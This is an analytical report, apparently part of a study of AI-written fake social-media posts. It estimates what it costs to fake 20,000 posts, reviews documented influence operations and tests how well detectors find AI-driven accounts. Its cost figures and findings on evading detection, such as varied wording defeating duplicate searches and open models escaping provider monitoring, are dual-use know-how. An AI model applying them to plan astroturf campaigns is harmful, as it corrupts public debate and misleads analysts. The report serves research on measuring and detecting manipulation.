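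Combining the lowest wage with the fastest writing gives about $0.06 a post, and the highest wage with the slowest writing gives $1.91. Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from these ranges and got an average of $0.44. This is higher than the $0.36 from dividing the middle wage by the middle speed, because slow writers raise the average more than fast writers lower it. At $0.44 each, the 20,000 posts would cost $8,800, but this is only a rough central figure, since the extremes give about $1,100 and $38,000.

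### Paying people to check a model's drafts

In 2023 Musser thought that most operators would want a person to check what a model wrote. The cost then depends on how much faster a person can check a draft than write a post, a factor Musser calls *α*, and on the share of drafts that are good enough to use, *p*. If the model costs *m* per draft, checking drafts is cheaper than writing whenever:

(*w*/(*αL*) + *m*) / *p* < *w*/*L*

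The part in brackets is the cost of producing and checking one draft. Dividing by *p* spreads the cost of the rejected drafts over the ones the operator uses.

Suppose a worker earns $6 an hour and writes 12 posts an hour, so each post costs 50 cents. The same worker can check 60 AI-written drafts an hour, at 10 cents each, and generating each draft costs another cent. If three in four drafts are usable, each usable post costs 11 / 0.75, or about 15 cents, which is 71% less. If only one in five is usable, each usable post costs 55 cents, more than one the worker writes. The two methods cost the same when 11/50, or 22%, of drafts are usable.

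In Musser's estimates, a model broke even on average when 25% of its drafts were usable, and 95% of the random combinations had a break-even point between 12% and 51%. When 75% of drafts were usable, the average saving was 67%, and it approached 70% for a very reliable model. That would save about $3 million over ten million tweets. For the 20,000 posts about the AI bill, a 67% saving reduces the text cost from $8,800 to about $2,900.

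Nearly all the remaining cost is the checker's wages, so a cheaper model would barely reduce it. The estimate also depends heavily on *α*, which Musser varied from 2 to 10. That range came from studies of programmers who used AI to complete code, and nobody has shown that the same speedup applies to checking political posts.

A company that hosts a model can also raise an operator's costs by looking for misuse and closing accounts. Musser estimated that the company would have to catch about 4% of outputs to make the operator go back to human writers, if they were the only alternative. But an operator can also download an openly available model that nobody monitors. If that model performed 90% as well as the hosted one, monitoring could add less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of ten million posts. That is less than 2.5 cents a post, or $500 for 20,000 posts.

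### Letting the model write alone

Musser assumed that a post takes about 40 *tokens*, the word fragments by which companies price AI text. At spring 2023 prices, a post cost 0.24 cents from the most powerful model OpenAI sold and 0.06 cents from another company's model. Musser put the cost at up to 2.4 cents for operators who ran models on their own machines. Twenty thousand posts would have cost between $12 and $480 if nobody checked them.

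Prices have since fallen so far that the text is nearly free. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a study of what companies pay to use AI in computer security, put the average price of renting a suitable graphics processor from a major cloud provider at $8 an hour in September 2026. It conservatively assumed that the processor handles 3,000 tokens a second with a small open model. At that speed, generating the 20,000 posts, which total 800,000 tokens, would take under four and a half minutes and cost about 60 cents. If the model also had to read 400 tokens of instructions and background for each post, the job would take 49 minutes and cost about $6.50.

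A better model costs more, but not enough to matter. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found that each AI-written scam email cost 0.2 to 0.4 cents at the prices companies charge for access to their models. Twenty thousand emails would cost $40 to $80, and posts are usually shorter. The gap between small and large models has also narrowed. According to *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025), medium-sized models that run on high-end consumer hardware now write as well as larger ones once did and cost up to 30 times less to run.

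Whether an operator can leave out the checker depends on the quality of the posts. In the NATO centre's 2025 experiment, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues had a model write posts and software publish them on all the platforms in the test, with no person involved after the initial set-up. The process worked from end to end, but the posts were non-political, and the team did not report how many a careful operator would have rejected. An operator who only wants to inflate a count can accept a lot of bad posts, because they count as much as good ones.

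### The bill for 20,000 posts

At ten cents per verification, the 4,000 accounts cost $400 however the operator produces the text:

| How the operator gets the text | Text | Accounts | Total | Text as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write every post | $8,800 | $400 | $9,200 | 96% |
| People check AI drafts | $2,900 | $400 | $3,300 | 88% |
| AI alone, 2023 prices | up to $480 | $400 | up to $880 | up to 55% |
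| AI alone, 2026 prices | up to $80 | $400 | up to $480 | up to 17% |
| 100 hand-written posts, each copied 200 times | $44 | $400 | $444 | 10% |

AI reduces the cost of 20,000 different posts by about 95%, and almost all of that saving was available by 2023. Even if text became free, an operator in 2026 would save at most another $80. Accounts now make up most of the cost, and AI does not lower the price of the phone numbers needed to open them.

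These totals leave out the cost of publishing the AI-written posts. The $8,800 for human writers includes publishing, because Musser's figures for them are based on the posts they published in a shift. Software that publishes posts needs someone to set it up, and a platform may interrupt it. Two full weeks of one worker's time at Musser's highest wage would add about $760 and more than double the cheapest AI total. An operator who adapted an open model to the task might also pay a fixed cost, which Musser put at $600 in 2023. This too would exceed the cost of generating the posts, but the operator would recover it after about 1,400 posts that people would otherwise have written.

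Sellers' prices for comments provide a check on the whole calculation, because they have to cover accounts, text, delivery, replacements and profit. COTSI cites the centre's 2022 finding that €10 bought about 200 comments, or 5 cents each. At that price, 20,000 would have cost €1,000. On X in 2025, a basket of comments, likes, followers and views cost €12.08. Assigning that whole price to the comments gives at most 12 cents each, or €2,400 for 20,000. Both totals are far below the $9,200 for hand-written posts, and the 2022 purchase was made before ChatGPT came out. The 5-cent price was below Musser's lowest estimate for writing alone, so the sellers were probably not paying anyone to compose each comment. A comment under a customer's post is a slightly different product from a post about a bill, but it counts towards volume if it contains the search terms.

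Bills of this size are ordinary for the sellers. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit, which analysed the payments for the NATO centre, found that one seller had received 681 payments worth about $265,000 in a little over two years, an average of about $390, and another had received 1,307 worth about $124,000, an average of about $95. The average order may be somewhat smaller, since payment services often combine money from several customers.

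### Copied text and bought likes

Long before AI, an operator who didn't need 20,000 different posts could buy volume cheaply. The text for 100 posts, each published 200 times, costs $44. Musser considered the objection that real campaigns copy text, and replied that the reported output of Russian workers already reflected such shortcuts. That may be true of those workers, but a campaign that publishes each post 200 times copies far more than a worker who writes five tweets an hour.

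Musser's other reply, which matters more to an analyst, is that copied text gives a campaign away, so a model that writes something new each time improves the campaign even if it saves no money. If the analyst removes duplicates, the 20,000 copied posts shrink to 100 and raise support for the bill from 40% to only 40.06%. The 20,000 AI-written posts all remain and raise it to 50%. Before AI, fooling an analyst who removed duplicates cost about $9,200, compared with $444 for one who did not. In 2026, fooling either one costs about the same.

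Likes were cheap even earlier. In 2019, NATO StratCom COE paid €300 for 25,750 likes plus thousands of comments, views and followers, so each like cost at most about a cent. By 2022, €10 bought about 10,000 likes. In the engagement-weighted version of the AI-bill example, the operator needed 200,000 likes to reach 50%, which would have cost about €200 at the 2022 price.

The price of moving support from 40% to 50% therefore depends on what the analyst counts. An analyst who counts accounts instead of posts would need to be fooled by 8,000 accounts, each of which has to post only once:

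| What the analyst counts | What the operator needs | Cost with hand-written text | Cost with AI text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 20,000 posts from 4,000 accounts | $9,200 | up to $480 |
| Accounts | 8,000 posts from 8,000 accounts | $4,320 | up to $832 |
| Likes | 200,000 likes | about €200 | about €200 |

When people wrote the posts, counting accounts instead of posts made volume cheaper to fake, because the operator needed fewer posts. Now that text is almost free, counting accounts makes faking volume nearly twice as expensive. The measure weighted by likes was the cheapest to inflate both before and after AI. The €200 figure uses average 2022 prices, and likes on X may cost more now that the platform's basket has become so expensive. But their price would have to more than double before buying them cost as much as buying the posts.

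### Running accounts may cost more than writing

Musser warned that maintaining a large set of fake accounts often costs more than producing the content. Ten cents pays only for an account's phone number, so this can be true even though text makes up 96% of the cost of hand-written posts at that price. An account that exists only to post five times about one bill is easy for a platform or an analyst to recognise.

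Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk report that bot farms, businesses that run fake accounts in bulk, give new accounts a period of ordinary activity before using them. Paying a person Musser's middle wage of $5.47 an hour to do this for ten minutes per account adds about $3,600 for 4,000 accounts. At 23 minutes per account, the accounts cost as much as writing all 20,000 posts by hand. Musser's warning is therefore plausible even without AI for any campaign that spends some time on its accounts. With AI-written text, the accounts always cost more than the text, since verification alone costs five times as much as the posts.

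Market prices also suggest that a well-prepared account is worth far more than a phone number. Accounts that can already run advertisements cost €1.44 on Facebook and Instagram, €3.59 on TikTok and €12.93 on YouTube, according to PPC Land. Ordinary fake accounts on the same platforms cost between 0.8 and 8.6 cents. Even at €1.44 each, 4,000 accounts would cost €5,760. These prices only roughly indicate how much extra preparation adds, because an advertising account is not the same as one with a convincing history.

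At the other extreme, a ready-made X account costs 1.3 euro cents, less than the average price of the verification needed to open one. Sellers may be getting rid of accounts they have already used or expect to lose, or they may be buying verifications for less than the average price. 4,000 of these accounts would cost €52, but most would probably not last long.

Customers who buy posts or comments from a bot farm share the cost of running its accounts. In each of the last three rounds, the NATO centre found that the accounts filling its orders also promoted other customers, including cryptocurrency schemes, influencers and politicians. Ukrainian authorities have closed more than 80 bot farms with about 10 million accounts, an average of roughly 125,000 each. A farm of that size could have 4,000 accounts post about a bill for a week and spread their upkeep across all the customers who use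 them. The cost that Musser warned of falls mainly on operators who keep their own accounts for a single purpose.

AI may reduce this cost too. According to *IO Factory*, AI-driven accounts can keep up ordinary-looking identities over long periods, work that would otherwise take a person 10 or 20 minutes per account. At the 2026 rental price, a small model could produce 1,000 tokens a day for each of 4,000 accounts for about $90 a month. But *IO Factory* describes a simulation, so it does not show how long such accounts survive on a real platform or what it costs to keep them there.

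Account removals add up in a long campaign. For an operator posting 20,000 fake posts every week for a year, opening and replacing accounts would cost about $6,400 at X's 2025 removal rate. Writing the million or so posts by hand would cost about $458,000, and having people check AI drafts would cost about $151,000. A model working alone would cost at most $4,200, so accounts would again be the larger expense. Before the cost of delivering the posts, the year's total would be about $464,000 without AI, which would need the budget of a government or a large company, and at most about $10,600 with a model working alone.

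### Where AI makes little difference

Faking volume on a small subject was affordable even before AI could write the posts. In the search for the bill's official number, 400 fake posts were enough to produce an even split. At Musser's average price, people could write them for $176, and 80 accounts would cost another $8. Using a language model would cut the total from $184 to under $10, but the higher price would not have stopped anyone who cared enough to manipulate the count.

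The result of the Reddit study of data centres by Koyama and colleagues would have been even cheaper to reverse. Writing the 150 extra posts needed for a tie would have cost $66, and each post would also have needed a comment to pass the study's filter. At the slower of Musser's two speeds, a person could write them all in a long weekend and would only need to buy the accounts. Cheap AI text therefore adds little to the existing risk for analysts who measure opinion on a single bill or a single town's data centre.

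## What operators of fake accounts have done with AI

Language models cut the cost of writing 20,000 different posts by about 95%. Some networks of fake accounts have posted more since 2023, but the ones that researchers have tracked longest have posted less. This suggests that the price of text was not the main thing holding operators back.

### The fox8 botnet of 2023

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes one of the first networks of social bots known to use a language model. ChatGPT often refused improper requests with an apology containing the phrase "as an AI language model", and the network's operator carelessly let some bots tweet the apology. Yang and Menczer searched for the phrase in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 9,112 accounts that had used it. Most were probably innocent, since about 76 in a sample of 100 seemed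 to belong to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. But several of the others kept linking to the same three dubious news sites, and a search for those links turned up 1,140 accounts. Yang and Menczer named the network fox8 after one of the sites.

The botnet had many accounts, but they posted little, averaging about 150 tweets and 74 followers each, although most were more than seven years old. They posted about 170,000 tweets in total, mostly promoting cryptocurrency. Retweets and quotes, which need little or no writing, made up 38% of each account's activity on average, and replies another 36%. The bots also replied to one another about twelve times as often as a comparison group of accounts that had mentioned AI.

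Yang and Menczer thought fox8 was "likely the tip of the iceberg", because more careful operators would not have posted the apologies. That is reasonable, but nobody can estimate from fox8 alone how many networks such operators ran.

### Pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X

Two Six Technologies, which sells this kind of analysis, compared pro-Russia and pro-China fake accounts on X in 2024, 2025 and 2026 in *More Sophistication, Less Slop*. It found that the accounts halved their posting over the period. The number of active accounts fluctuated between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, with no major increase. Even if posts per account halved, total volume would rise by a tenth if the number of accounts rose from 5,000 to 11,000.

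The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russia accounts and doubled among pro-China ones. The typical pro-Russia account went from using two languages to using six. Original posts did not get longer, and the accounts posted less often. Two Six concludes that operators probably used AI to improve their posts rather than to post more. Some of the images are plainly AI-made, but the use of AI for translation is an inference from the added languages.

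Only 10% of these accounts' posts in 2026 contained original content. The operators did not have to pay anyone to write the other 90%, so cheaper writing could not have saved them much. This would help explain why posting volume did not rise when the price of text fell sharply.

The typical account received only one engagement for every 3 to 50 posts. Each year, though, about 15 pro-Russia accounts had tens of thousands of followers and averaged 17 to 22 engagements per post. Some of those likes and shares came from other fake accounts, but many were real.

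Two Six counted an account as inauthentic if it shared pro-Russia or pro-China content without disclosing a government link, and was either automated or run by someone other than the person it claimed to be. Human experts and machine-learning models identified the accounts, with an average precision of 86% (the fraction of flagged accounts that were fake) and an average recall of 83% (the fraction of fakes that the models flagged). These errors nearly cancel in the total count. If the models flagged 10,000 accounts, 8,600 would be fake, and the true number of fakes would be 8,600 / 0.83, or about 10,400. The trend is less certain, because if accounts that act more like people are harder to catch, the models may have missed more of them in 2026 than in 2024. An average recall would not show this.

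The study also left out accounts created to push a single story, and accounts that post only about another country's politics without mentioning Russia, Ukraine or China. Both rules would exclude a network created to argue about an American AI bill.

### Cheap content and well-placed comments

*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report from Graphika, another company that sells social-media analysis, reached a different conclusion about scale. It reviewed nine influence operations, most linked to Russia or China, and found that AI had increased the speed and scale of production, but quality stayed low. The operations published broken text, stiff synthetic presenters and articles that still contained instructions to the AI.

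Both findings can be true because Two Six counted posts on X, while much of Graphika's evidence is about websites and videos. CopyCop, a Russia-linked operation, set up more than 200 websites in 2025. Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 YouTube channels promoting China, had produced more than 4,500 videos by 2023. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy did not measure output before and after the operators adopted AI, so their claim that output grew is a judgment based on documented cases.

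One of the nine did write short posts in bulk. In June 2025 OpenAI exposed Sneer Review, a probably Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write posts and the comments beneath them. Graphika then saw accounts on X using the same method for pro-China, anti-China and pro-Russia campaigns, and for campaigns supporting India's ruling party. It inferred that a commercial operator was probably serving several clients at once. Such clients may well be paying for volume, but the accounts attracted little attention except from one another.

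A single count can be misleading. The Shadow Play channels had 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers, but some of their videos had no comments, and the comments on others probably came from fake accounts. The channels would have looked very successful on a measure weighted by views.

Cyabra, a company that sells tools for detecting fake accounts, describes a different use of AI in an analysis included in the NATO centre's 2025 report by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues. Cyabra compared fake accounts from 2018 to 2023 with ones from 2024 and 2025 on X, Facebook, TikTok and VKontakte. The older accounts mostly posted on their own pages and promoted one another. Many of the newer ones comment under posts by journalists, influencers and politicians, where a few comments can reach the poster's whole audience. Their comments fit the conversation and use fewer hashtags.

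How much such comments add to measured volume depends on how an analyst collects posts. A search for posts containing "AI bill" may miss a reply that says "this would ruin small firms", and a search by hashtag will miss more of these replies. Counting every comment under popular posts would include them all. The Reddit study of data centres reported comment totals as well as post totals, so such comments could have inflated its figures.

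Cyabra's main example is the online discussion of Russian drones that entered Polish airspace in September 2025. Cyabra judged 22% of 3,622 profiles to be fake. The NATO report presents the case as indicative and gives no error rates, and Cyabra's own analysts did the manual checking. If a classifier wrongly flagged 10% of real people, those errors could account for nearly half of the 22%.

### Where output has grown

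Operation Overload, a pro-Russia campaign that impersonates news outlets and officials, shows the clearest numerical increase in output. RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, a reprint of a WIRED article, reports findings by the research groups Reset Tech and Check First. The campaign made 230 pieces of content in the year to June 2024 and 587 in a later eight-month period, most of them with AI tools. Its monthly output nearly quadrupled, from about 19 pieces to 73, but that is still only two or three a day. The effect on social-media volume depends on how many accounts post each piece, and accounts could already repost content for almost nothing.

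New Geopolitics' *The Infinite Slop Machine* documents a network of more than 29 YouTube accounts that published large numbers of AI-made videos about world politics between March and December 2025. Both cases involve images or video, which used to take much more labour to produce than a sentence of text.

The AI-made Trump supporters reported in April 2026 are the best example of a new kind of fake account. In an article that The Star reprinted, The New York Times said it had tracked them since January and found at least 304 accounts on TikTok. Researchers at Purdue University found another dozen on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook, and an analyst at the security company Alethea found nine on YouTube. None of the accounts the newspaper reviewed disclosed that the people in them were AI-generated. Several had more than 35,000 followers, and some posts had more than 500,000 views. Neither the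 newspaper nor the researchers it consulted found a similar left-leaning network.

In a count of videos, these accounts would appear to be hundreds of different people, although some were obviously related. A blonde at a racetrack, a brunette at a stadium and a redhead at a basketball court said the same sentence under the same ungrammatical caption. One account posted 37 videos in under three months, during which its presenter changed appearance six times.

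If all 304 accounts had posted at that rate, they would have produced about 11,200 videos. A co-founder of an AI advertising company estimated that each post cost $1 to $3 to make, which would put the total between $11,000 and $34,000. That total is rough because the posting rate comes from a single account. At these prices, videos of AI-made people cost far more than AI-written text, which costs at most 0.4 cents a post. At $1 each, the 20,000 posts in the AI-bill example would cost $20,000.

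TikTok said it had found "zero indication of covert influence operations" behind the 304 accounts and that they belonged to spammers seeking engagement. The newspaper's experts could not tell who was responsible. TikTok has better evidence than outsiders do, but it has an interest in giving the less alarming answer. Whatever the motive, the accounts' posts add the same amount to a count of posts.

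Before the 2026 midterms, Russian operators used bots, an older form of manipulation, to make AI-made videos look popular. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that bots were inflating the view counts of fabricated clips, including some in which actors such as Robert De Niro and Julia Roberts appear to attack Democrats.

### How well detectors find AI-written accounts

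Botometer, which Yang and Menczer had helped develop, detected almost none of the fox8 accounts. Its training predated ChatGPT, and the accounts had varied activity and plausible profiles. The researchers then tried two detectors of AI-written text. One, GPTZero, gave scores near zero even to the apologies that ChatGPT had certainly written.

The other detector, made by OpenAI, seemed better at first. When Yang and Menczer averaged its scores over each account's tweets, it separated the bots from an equal number of people reasonably well. But when they applied the same cut-off to 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, it flagged 815 of them, or 41%. They inspected the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Very short tweets caused many of the errors. For example, "thank you" and "amen" both scored above the cut-off.

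Reported accuracy is much higher for newer classifiers. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined profile details, posting patterns and the scores of two AI-text detectors, and classified 98.46% of accounts correctly in one collection and 97.50% in another. Accuracy would probably be lower in real use. One collection consists of the fox8 accounts and an equal number of people whose tweets researchers had gathered years before ChatGPT, so a classifier could separate the groups partly by the age of the tweets or by how often they mention cryptocurrency. The other collection comes from a simulation.

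A classifier that correctly identified 98% of bots and 98% of people in real use would still flag mostly people if AI-driven accounts were rare. If one in every 100 accounts were a bot, about two-thirds of the flagged accounts would belong to people.

Searching for copied text was the most practical method available to outsiders, and it is the method that AI weakens most. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, measured the loss on Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast to subscribers. They added invented campaigns of 5 to 20 channels to real messages about the wars in Gaza and Iran, so they knew exactly which channels were fake. A language model wrote the campaigns' posts. They scored each detector by its AUC, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

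| What the detector compares | Campaign | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Every channel posts the same text | 1.00 |
| Identical text | Each channel has its own wording | 0.36–0.53 |
| Similar words | Own wording, same invented names | 0.86–0.93 |
| Similar meaning | Own wording, four campaign posts a day per channel | 1.00 |
| Similar meaning | Own wording, vague claims, one campaign post a day per channel | 0.87–0.94 |

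Searching for identical text did no better than guessing once the wording varied. Comparing meanings worked on every campaign that posted often, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. Similarity of meaning is therefore the most reliable signal when posts are reworded, and an outside analyst can compute it from the posts alone.

The result in the last row of the table is weaker than it looks. At most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign, because real channels that repeated the same sources resembled one another even more than the fake ones did. To catch 80% of the fakes in the hardest case, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the real channels. It flagged 30% of the channels classed as "alternative geopolitics" and none of the Israeli ones, though some of these groups had as few as eight channels.

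If an analyst deletes flagged accounts, these uneven errors would introduce a new bias. Suppose opponents of a data centre mostly write about water, while supporters write about jobs, taxes and national security. The opponents' posts would be closer in meaning to one another, so the detector would wrongly flag more of their accounts. Deleting those accounts would make support appear to rise.

The quiet campaigns also resemble the one in the AI-bill example, where 4,000 accounts each posted five times in a week, though the test used only ten channels for its quiet campaigns. A larger group might stand out more, because each account would have thousands of others to match, and the detector that compared words did find larger campaigns more easily than small ones. But a popular cause also has thousands of real supporters who say much the same thing.

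Some simulations suggest that AI-driven accounts may coordinate visibly without being told to. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated network of 50 AI agents, ten of which had to promote a candidate and a hashtag. When those ten learned who their teammates were, they shared one another's posts more and wrote more alike, almost as much as when they voted on strategy. But the similarity may come from the model rather than from coordination, which would make it less useful for detection. In a simulated Telegram built by Antonakaki and Ioannidis, even channels with no campaign to promote were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real channels. All their detectors failed in the simulation because every channel looked coordinated.

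### How many posts a machine wrote

Even if detectors cannot reliably identify individual accounts, they may still give a rough estimate of how many posts are machine-written. Only some of those posts come from fake accounts, because many sincere people also use AI to write.

La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd*, examined comments from 51 large Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024. They set a very strict detection threshold and kept only comments of at least 250 tokens, about 9 million out of 38 million. Machine-written text was rare overall but reached 8.46% of these comments in one month in r/teenagers. In r/politics it never exceeded 1.28%. If all the machine-written comments at that r/politics peak had been fakes on one side of an otherwise evenly split debate, they would have moved the split from 50–50 to about 50.6–49.4.

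The true figure could be higher than that, because the strict threshold misses some machine-written text and three-quarters of the comments were too short to test. The monthly figure peaked in 2023 in all five types of community, although AI tools kept improving and spreading. The novelty may have worn off, or text from newer models may be harder to detect.

*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) used average detector scores instead of labelling individual posts. It compared posts in communities where people seek information with posts in other communities, before and after ChatGPT. The difference implied that the share of machine-written posts had grown by 2.1 to 3.4 percentage points more in the information-seeking communities, depending on which language model the researchers used to calibrate the detector. This method would miss an increase that was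 equal in all communities. But the scores of Reddit posts as a whole barely changed between 2021–22 and 2024–25, which is weak evidence against a large overall increase. The detector only partly distinguished human from machine-written comments.

The estimated share of AI text is much higher on the open web than on Reddit. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. Without its correction for detector errors, the estimate would have shown a substantial amount of AI text before ChatGPT existed. The web figures are more recent, and web pages are long enough for detectors to work well, which may explain part of the gap with Reddit. The one-in-four figure is not a reliable estimate for posts about an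 AI bill.

Sincere users who write with AI may also be more active. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) reports such a link, although people who already posted often may have been the first to adopt the tools. An analyst who deleted everything that looked machine-written could therefore remove some of the most active real users along with the fake accounts.

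### Why there has been no flood of posts

Platforms may be punishing high volume. In the NATO centre's tests, X removed many more fake accounts in 2025 than in 2024, and Two Six saw posting halve on X. TikTok removed hardly any in 2025, and the AI-made Trump supporters multiplied there a few months later. This pattern is consistent with enforcement having an effect, but it comes from only two platforms, and Two Six studied accounts run by different operators from those in the NATO test.

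Replacing 4,000 accounts on X costs about $116 a week, which would not deter a government, and this is a reason to doubt that removing accounts deters operators. Losing an account with 30,000 followers hurts an operator more, because a ten-cent account cannot replace it. Removals therefore give operators a good reason to protect established accounts by posting less from them, but they are a weaker deterrent to someone who wants only a week of volume from disposable accounts.

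Operators may also care more about persuading people than about raising a count, as their spending on real people suggests. Bensinger and Thompson (2026), in *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content*, identified more than 100 people whom a progressive group had paid up to $30 a post for videos about the cost of living. Similar campaigns paid people to call for tighter regulation of AI. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports that more than 80 influencers on X were likely paid to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Model Republic, which is published by the Midas Project, a group critical of AI companies, infers most of the payments from patterns in the posts, though one post disclosed that it was an advertisement.

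A post by a real person costs $30, about 7,500 times as much as one by a language model. Nobody who wanted only a higher post count would pay that. One of these paid videos had nearly 3 million views, whereas the typical account in Two Six's study needed several posts to get a single like. But some operators also want high numbers, and used bots to inflate view counts before the midterms, presumably because a clip that seems popular is more persuasive.

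The third possibility is that the better-run networks are going undetected. Yang and Menczer found fox8 through its operator's mistakes. OpenAI found Sneer Review and the China-linked accounts that posted about American data centres because their operators used ChatGPT. An operator running an open model would leave no such record with an AI company. Graphika's nine cases had all been caught already, and the quiet campaigns that Antonakaki and Ioannidis describe show that a careful group can be hard to separate from real users.

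This explanation is hard to disprove, but the Reddit studies make it somewhat less plausible. A hidden network large enough to dominate political discussion on Reddit would probably have raised the share of machine-written text, but up to 2024 that share was tiny among long comments in r/politics. There is no comparable estimate for X, where posts are shorter and detectors are less reliable.

Enforcement and a preference for persuasion together best explain the evidence on the pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X. Both would lead operators to post less often and put more effort into each post, and most of their posts had never needed a writer. These networks are a poor guide to what a company or campaign group might do during a vote on an AI bill, because it might want to show legislators that most people agree with it. For that purpose, a large number of posts is worth buying even if nobody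 reads them.

The hidden networks matter most on narrow subjects. In the search for the bill's official number, 80 accounts posting five times each were enough to turn 40% support into an even split. Such a network would be far smaller than any Two Six tracked. Its accounts would have no reason to mention Russia or China and could disappear after a week, so a study designed like Two Six's would not count them.

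## Test a claim of manipulation: the US data-centre debate of 2026

In 2026, American investors and politicians claimed that China was behind much of the public opposition to data centres. An analyst can check this claim more closely than most claims of manipulation, because two companies exposed fake accounts that had posted about data centres, a researcher recovered some of the posts, and dozens of communities voted on the subject.

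### The accounts OpenAI banned

The first evidence came in June from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The company had banned two groups of ChatGPT users it thought were working from China.

OpenAI named one group "Data Center Bandwagon". These users wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese and asked mainly for short English comments and cartoons saying that data centres were raising ordinary families' electricity bills. Accounts posing as Americans posted this material on X with links to real news stories and hashtags such as #capacityauction, which refers to auctions in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. OpenAI believes the users worked for a private Chinese technology company whose clients include provincial governments. They also asked for insults aimed at Chinese dissidents abroad.

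The "Tech and Tariffs" users asked for comments and cartoons that criticised American tariffs and accused the United States of trying to dominate technologies such as AI and 5G. One of them called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. Other fake accounts, which spread a false story about a leak of ChatGPT users' data, often reposted the group's content. The group posted mainly about rivalry between the United States and China, so it would have added little to a count of posts about data centres.

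Ben Nimmo, who led OpenAI's investigation, had earlier devised a way of rating such operations by how far their posts travel. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, uses six categories:

| Category | How far the operation spreads |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
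| Four | Mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

OpenAI put the Tech and Tariffs accounts in Category One and found that most of their posts had received little or no engagement. It did not publish a separate rating for the data-centre accounts. CyberScoop, a computer-security news site, reports that one campaign scored 1 and the other 2. The data-centre campaign probably scored 2, since OpenAI found its material on several platforms. OpenAI saw no sign that either campaign's posts had spread beyond the operators' own accounts.

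A low score on the scale suggests that an operation persuaded few people, but it doesn't rule out inflated volume, because unread posts still add to the total. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral but has limits for others. The 20,000 fakes in the AI-bill example would rate only Category One.

### What X announced

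On 27 August, X announced that it had found a "bot farm" of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. In the statement, quoted in Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, X counted "200 accounts posting in a manner that could manipulate a legitimate debate" about AI and energy. The posts blamed data centres for higher electricity prices and a strained grid, and some included AI-made cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich at the public's expense.

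The 200 accounts were 0.1% of the farm. X did not say how often they had posted or how many people had seen the posts. DiResta also asked what the other 199,800 accounts had been doing, and whether the 200 belonged to a campaign against data centres or to a larger spam business that touched on the subject. An analyst needs the number of posts about data centres, and accounts that post about something else add none, however many there are.

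X and OpenAI probably found some of the same accounts. The hashtag #capacityauction appears in both OpenAI's report and X's screenshots, the cartoons have the same theme, and DiResta thinks the networks seem to overlap. Treating the two announcements as separate campaigns therefore risks counting the same posts twice.

### Linvill's search for the posts

Darren Linvill co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, which keeps data from accounts that X has suspended. Stan (2026) reports in *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* that Linvill searched this archive for #capacityauction and found 90 posts, all from January. He identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement, each of which had posted two or three times before X suspended it. Linvill called the episode a "non-story".

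Most of the posts were links, several of them to local coverage of an auction held by PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, in which the price had reached the maximum allowed. Fake accounts can therefore share accurate news. Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* identifies one of the publishers as the Southern Maryland Chronicle, a local news site. Its own readers may well have shared the article too, so an analyst who deleted every post with that link would risk deleting theirs.

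A search for one obscure hashtag would miss posts that used only the other tags OpenAI listed, #datacenters and #datacentersuccess, and posts with no tag. Going by the reported numbers, it seems to have missed some. If 59 accounts posted two or three times each, they wrote 118 to 177 posts, so the search missed at least 28. Stan had not seen Linvill's spreadsheet and could not settle the question.

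The 59 accounts are also less than a third of the 200 that X counted, and the rest may have behaved differently. Linvill's archive covers X, but the Bandwagon users had also written a detailed plan for Facebook. OpenAI does not say how many Facebook posts resulted from it.

Linvill told Business Insider that "no real humans saw these posts". The engagement figures don't quite prove that, because people can read a post without liking or sharing it, but it is a reasonable conclusion about new accounts that X suspended after two or three posts.

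### How far the accounts could have moved the count

To calculate the fake share from the 90 posts, an analyst also needs the number of genuine posts about data centres on X in January. X has not published that number, but an older figure allows a rough estimate. Fernández (2024), an X executive, wrote to Senator Mark Warner that posts about AI on the platform had drawn over 10 billion impressions (showings of a post to a user) in a year.

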